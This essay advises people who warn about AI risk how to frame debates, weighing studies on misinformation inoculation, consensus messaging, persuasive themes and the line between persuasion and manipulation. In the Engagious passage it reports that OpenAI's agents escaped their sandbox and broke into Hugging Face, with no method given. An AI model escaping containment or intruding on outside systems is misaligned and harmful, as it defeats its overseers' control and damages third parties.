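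Cook and colleagues' second experiment, with 392 Americans, tested a more aggressive kind of misinformation, a petition against climate science with 31,000 supposed signatories. After reading about the petition, strong supporters of free markets accepted climate change less, while people who didn't support free markets accepted it more. Other participants first read an explanation of the trick that used an old cigarette advertisement, which boasted of endorsements from 20,679 physicians, as its example. For them, the petition no longer widened the division between the two groups, even though the explanation hadn't mentioned it. People can therefore learn to recognise a general trick in a new case.

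Schmid and colleagues gave students a short explanation of false balance before a vaccine discussion. It helped whether or not an advocate replied to the denier, so a broadcaster could reuse one text before many programmes. But it protected people less than a reply did. In the two experiments that tested both, a reply accounted for about 8% and 13% of the variation in how much people's willingness to get vaccinated changed, compared with 4% and 2% for the explanation. A general audience might also pay less attention to the explanation than students did.

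The loss of trust in contrarians is a bigger problem for AI than for climate, where it does little harm if the contrarians are wrong. Viewers who have just read about tobacco companies might become suspicious of Melanie Mitchell, a university researcher with a reasoned case. They might equally become suspicious of Eliezer Yudkowsky, because he is nearly certain of extinction, which puts him further from the typical researcher than most sceptics are.

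The host of an AI debate should explain why the guests were chosen, without discrediting either of them. The host could say, "We invited these two guests because they disagree strongly. Most AI researchers' views fall somewhere between theirs." This would be accurate if one guest put the chance of catastrophe at 95% and the other put it close to zero, but not if both were moderates.

### Why not claim a consensus?

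Telling people that scientists agree can shift public opinion on AI, at least when the message is about AI that benefits society. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments with such messages. The messages increased people's sense that scientists agree, which made people's beliefs more favourable and gave them more hope. These changes increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. Hope mattered more when people thought scientists could work together effectively, and beliefs mattered more when they didn't.

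Saying "Scientists agree that AI could wipe out humanity" would currently mislead people. Most researchers probably agree if "could" means that the chance is above zero, but many listeners will take it to mean that scientists expect extinction or consider it quite likely. Half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance at 5% or less. "Many AI researchers take this risk seriously" is accurate and doesn't claim a consensus.

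If a warner exaggerates the consensus among AI researchers and the opponent then reads out the real figures, viewers may well also trust those researchers less. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, examined how consensus messages about climate change affect the credibility of climate scientists as well as belief in the science.

### What to say about the risk

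Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst.

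Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Jobs ranked first on average and children second, and all three messages about children did about equally well.

This kind of test ranks messages but can't show whether any of them, from first place to last, would persuade people to act. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

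Jobs scored much lower in a British trial described in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder. Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction came last in both studies, so it is probably a poor theme for getting the public to act, but the best alternative is less certain.

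Some people who warn about AI think they should state the risk they believe in anyway, and they have a good case. Getting people to act is only one aim, and unopposed arguments about extinction tend to raise concern about it. Warnings of extinction can also persuade politicians. According to the same forum post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used them to get more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures.

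Concentrating on jobs and children could also lead to laws that don't reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce that risk. But they accept that politicians might stop at something like age limits for chatbots.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that a speaker can discuss both. In July 2026, the American research firm played groups of conservatives and liberals a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

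In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. The script began with current concerns such as jobs and data centres, moved on to the break-in and then to future catastrophe, and ended with policies. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed catastrophe as implausible.

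These were focus groups, so they can't measure the size of the effect. The second script also included an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction, which may have helped. Still, a speaker loses little by starting with a real event, and doing so makes it harder for the opponent to call the whole subject fantasy.

Deciding how to describe what the AI did is harder. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises against metaphors that suggest AI thinks or decides on its own. The institute says people who see AI as having humanlike intelligence are more likely to accept harm as inevitable and to assume nobody can intervene. This advice is awkward for someone whose main claim is that AI may one day act against people's wishes.

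The evidence for applying this advice to warnings about extinction is weak. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) reports experiments that tested messages about bias on 7,867 Americans in 2022 and 2023. Hou and colleagues later found that describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's opinions. A reasonable compromise is to describe what the agents did without saying what they wanted.

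### Giving listeners something to do

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Jacob Coxon didn't tell the public how to respond to his warning. A friend who reports on the arts had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini couldn't find an answer in Coxon's post. He mainly urged other AI researchers to call for different conditions.

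Forlini also wanted documents and examples of misconduct, but this criticism is less convincing. Coxon was objecting to a race that the companies run in public, so he may have had no secrets to reveal. Forlini herself thought his vagueness might make it easier for other researchers to speak up. But Coxon gave interviews on national television, and he should have expected viewers to ask what they could do.

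The most promising approach for people who warn about AI is to propose specific policies. Engagious found that people supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

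Speakers should recommend the policy they think would work, even if it is an unpopular treaty. Someone who believes that a superintelligent system would prevent people from switching it off shouldn't offer an off switch as the solution, even if the idea is popular. Speakers should also name one thing a viewer could do that week to support the policy, such as asking a candidate where they stand on it.

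### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. They note that publicity about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may make people think such deaths are more common than they are. They still consider vivid stories useful for making AI a political priority, "regardless of how common they may be".

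This advice goes too far. A campaigner who tells a story and relies on the audience overestimating the danger is manipulating people, even if every word is true. Telling the same story is fair if the campaigner also says how rare such cases seem to be.

Speakers can test a method of persuasion by asking whether it would still work if they explained it to the audience. For example, a speaker can say, "I'm starting with the Hugging Face break-in because it really happened." The speaker should add that the break-in is evidence that safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. Starting with jobs also passes the test if the speaker goes on to say that extinction is the greater fear, but not if the speaker hides that fear because it did badly in a message test.

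People who warn about AI need to be equally careful with numbers. If a speaker's 25% estimate covers every way that AI could go very badly, it is false to present it as the chance of extinction, even if doing so works well on television.

A producer who invites two people with extreme views because they will argue well can tell viewers so. If the producer would be embarrassed to say this on air, the programme shouldn't present the guests as the two sides of the field.
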